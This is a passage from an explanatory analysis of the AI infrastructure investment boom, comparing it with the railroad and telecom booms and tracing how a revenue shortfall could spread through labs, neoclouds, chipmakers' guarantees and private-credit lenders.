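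| Telecommunications, around 2000 | 1.1% | Debt, including loans from equipment makers | Decades for fiber-optic cable |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | Company cash, with a growing share of debt | About 5 years for chips and 20 for buildings |

The ranking by size is uncertain. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh put average spending at 2.4% of GDP for railroads, 0.8% for telecommunications and 2.8% for AI. The railroad figure leaves out locomotives and cars. More importantly, the AI figure depends on companies finishing 183 gigawatts of announced projects by 2032 and spending heavily on later ones, and the IEA doubts that power grids can keep up. If companies spent half as much, the AI average would be 1.8%, below the railroad figure.

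*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It finds that spending on data centers and chip factories had risen to about 1% of American GDP by mid-2025, half the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. The paper measures money already spent, while Van Nieuwerburgh projects what companies may spend. It also compares that spending with all business spending on computers and software, rather than with telephone and internet networks. So AI becomes the largest boom only if most of the planned construction happens.

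They also noticed a difference that affects who pays. Companies that used computers drove investment in the 1990s, while the current spending comes mainly from companies that produce the technology and are building ahead of their customers.

BCG's argument about funding is stronger. Around 2000, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily in expectation of traffic that took years to arrive, and they had no advertising or software business to fall back on. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent customers money to buy their products and lost much of it when those customers failed. Some chipmakers now take a similar risk by investing in their AI customers or guaranteeing their debts, but the AI industry also has several companies rich enough to take losses without failing.

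AI chips have a shorter useful life than fiber, which is a less comforting difference. Someone who bought a bankrupt company's fiber in 2002 could leave it in the ground until traffic caught up. An AI chip that sits idle for three years loses most of its useful life, and computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of a site's cost. Building AI sites too early therefore wastes a larger share of the investment than laying fiber too early did. But a glut of AI chips would also clear faster. If companies stopped replacing old chips, most of the excess would be gone in about five years, and the buildings and power connections could still be used for new ones.

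A technology can succeed while its first investors lose their money. Chicago Booth notes that the fiber of the late 1990s became indispensable, although many of the arrangements that financed its first owners collapsed. Even if the AI industry is successful in 2035, the people who lent to it in 2026 may not have been repaid.

Earlier investment booms also give a rough idea of the wider damage. Aldasoro and colleagues looked at six and found that economic growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average after they ended. The worst slowdown followed the dot-com boom, even though that boom was small relative to the economy. Six booms are too few to predict whether the AI boom will end the same way.

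### How a revenue shortfall would spread

If companies decided in 2029 that AI was worth having, but worth far less than the industry needs them to pay, labs would sell fewer tokens than planned and need fewer chips.

They would probably first give up the capacity they rent for short periods. Anthropic spent $5 billion on such capacity in the third quarter of 2026, equal to about half of its computing and infrastructure expense. It could save much of that quickly, but the companies renting it the chips would lose the income. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that hyperscalers could similarly move work from leased buildings into their own. Neoclouds and independent landlords would therefore have idle capacity before the largest companies did.

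A price war would follow. The owner of the one-gigawatt site needs about $3 per chip per hour to cover its costs, but only about 17 cents of that is for electricity. Once the chips are in place, renting them out for $1 an hour loses less money than leaving them idle. Every owner faces the same choice, so prices could fall a long way before anyone switched machines off. Companies that buy AI would benefit, at least for a while.

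Lower prices would spread the losses to the labs. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its computing and infrastructure expense. If its prices had been 42% lower, with the same usage, its revenue would have only covered that expense, leaving nothing for salaries. A lab that mainly uses short-term capacity could cut its costs to match the lower revenue, but one with long contracts would have to keep paying, raise more money or renegotiate.

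Neoclouds would have more trouble repaying their debts, which can outlast their customer contracts. Schmedders reports that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. If customers renewed at half the price, CoreWeave would have to make the last two years of payments with half the revenue. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Nvidia has promised to buy certain unsold capacity from CoreWeave until 2032, which would help CoreWeave but cost Nvidia money when its chip sales were falling.

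When a borrower can't pay, its shareholders lose first, then the junior lenders, then the senior lenders. Junior lenders charge more interest because they take losses before senior lenders do. A guarantee can change this order. Epoch AI describes a special-purpose vehicle that is borrowing $34.5 billion to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees most of the repayment on $30 billion of senior debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. The other $4.5 billion is junior debt with no guarantee, and it pays 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest part of the senior debt.

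Suppose Anthropic stopped paying while the vehicle still owed the full amount, and the used chips sold for $12 billion. The senior lenders would get the $12 billion, Broadcom would owe them the remaining $18 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. But Broadcom earns much of its money from AI chips, so it would probably have to pay when its own sales were collapsing. Chicago Booth compares Broadcom to the bond insurers that guaranteed risky debt before the 2008 financial crisis and then couldn't cover the losses.

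The same article describes a stress test of the whole system. In a severe downturn, AI-linked shares would lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value, while lenders would permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion, or 6% to 13% of the roughly $1.1 trillion of debt that Chicago Booth counts. The lenders' losses would fall first on private credit funds, which lend money they raise from pension plans and endowments, so retired teachers could lose money. Banks would lose less because they mostly hold senior debt.

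This is less alarming than 2008, when losses hit banks that had very little capital to absorb them. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that long-term debt finances most of these projects, whereas many of the investment vehicles that failed in 2008 had to borrow again every few weeks.

Estimates of how much debt is at risk differ widely. 许 reports Van Nieuwerburgh's preliminary count of about $1.4 trillion of debt in structures like Hyperion's, about half of it held by banks. Chicago Booth's figures for project loans, private credit and debt backed by chips or other assets total only about $545 billion. If the higher count is more accurate, the stress test probably understates the losses, and banks have more at stake than it assumes.

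The damage could also build slowly. Private loans rarely change hands, so funds can take months to admit that a loan has lost value. Chicago Booth expects failed refinancings, delayed projects and quiet restructurings rather than a sudden panic. That would give lenders time to adjust, but would also let others keep lending to projects already in trouble.

Lenders finance new sites partly on the basis of long contracts, and *The AI Infrastructure Debt Complex* describes how this process can reverse. If investors start to doubt that the contracts will last, companies' valuations fall, lenders offer them less, and the companies build less. A hyperscaler could set this off by cutting its spending plans, even if no large company defaulted.

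Slower construction would eventually reduce the revenue the industry needs from customers. At BCG's rate of $15 billion a year per gigawatt, canceling 20 gigawatts would reduce it by $300 billion a year. Companies would still owe the same debt on data centers they had already built.
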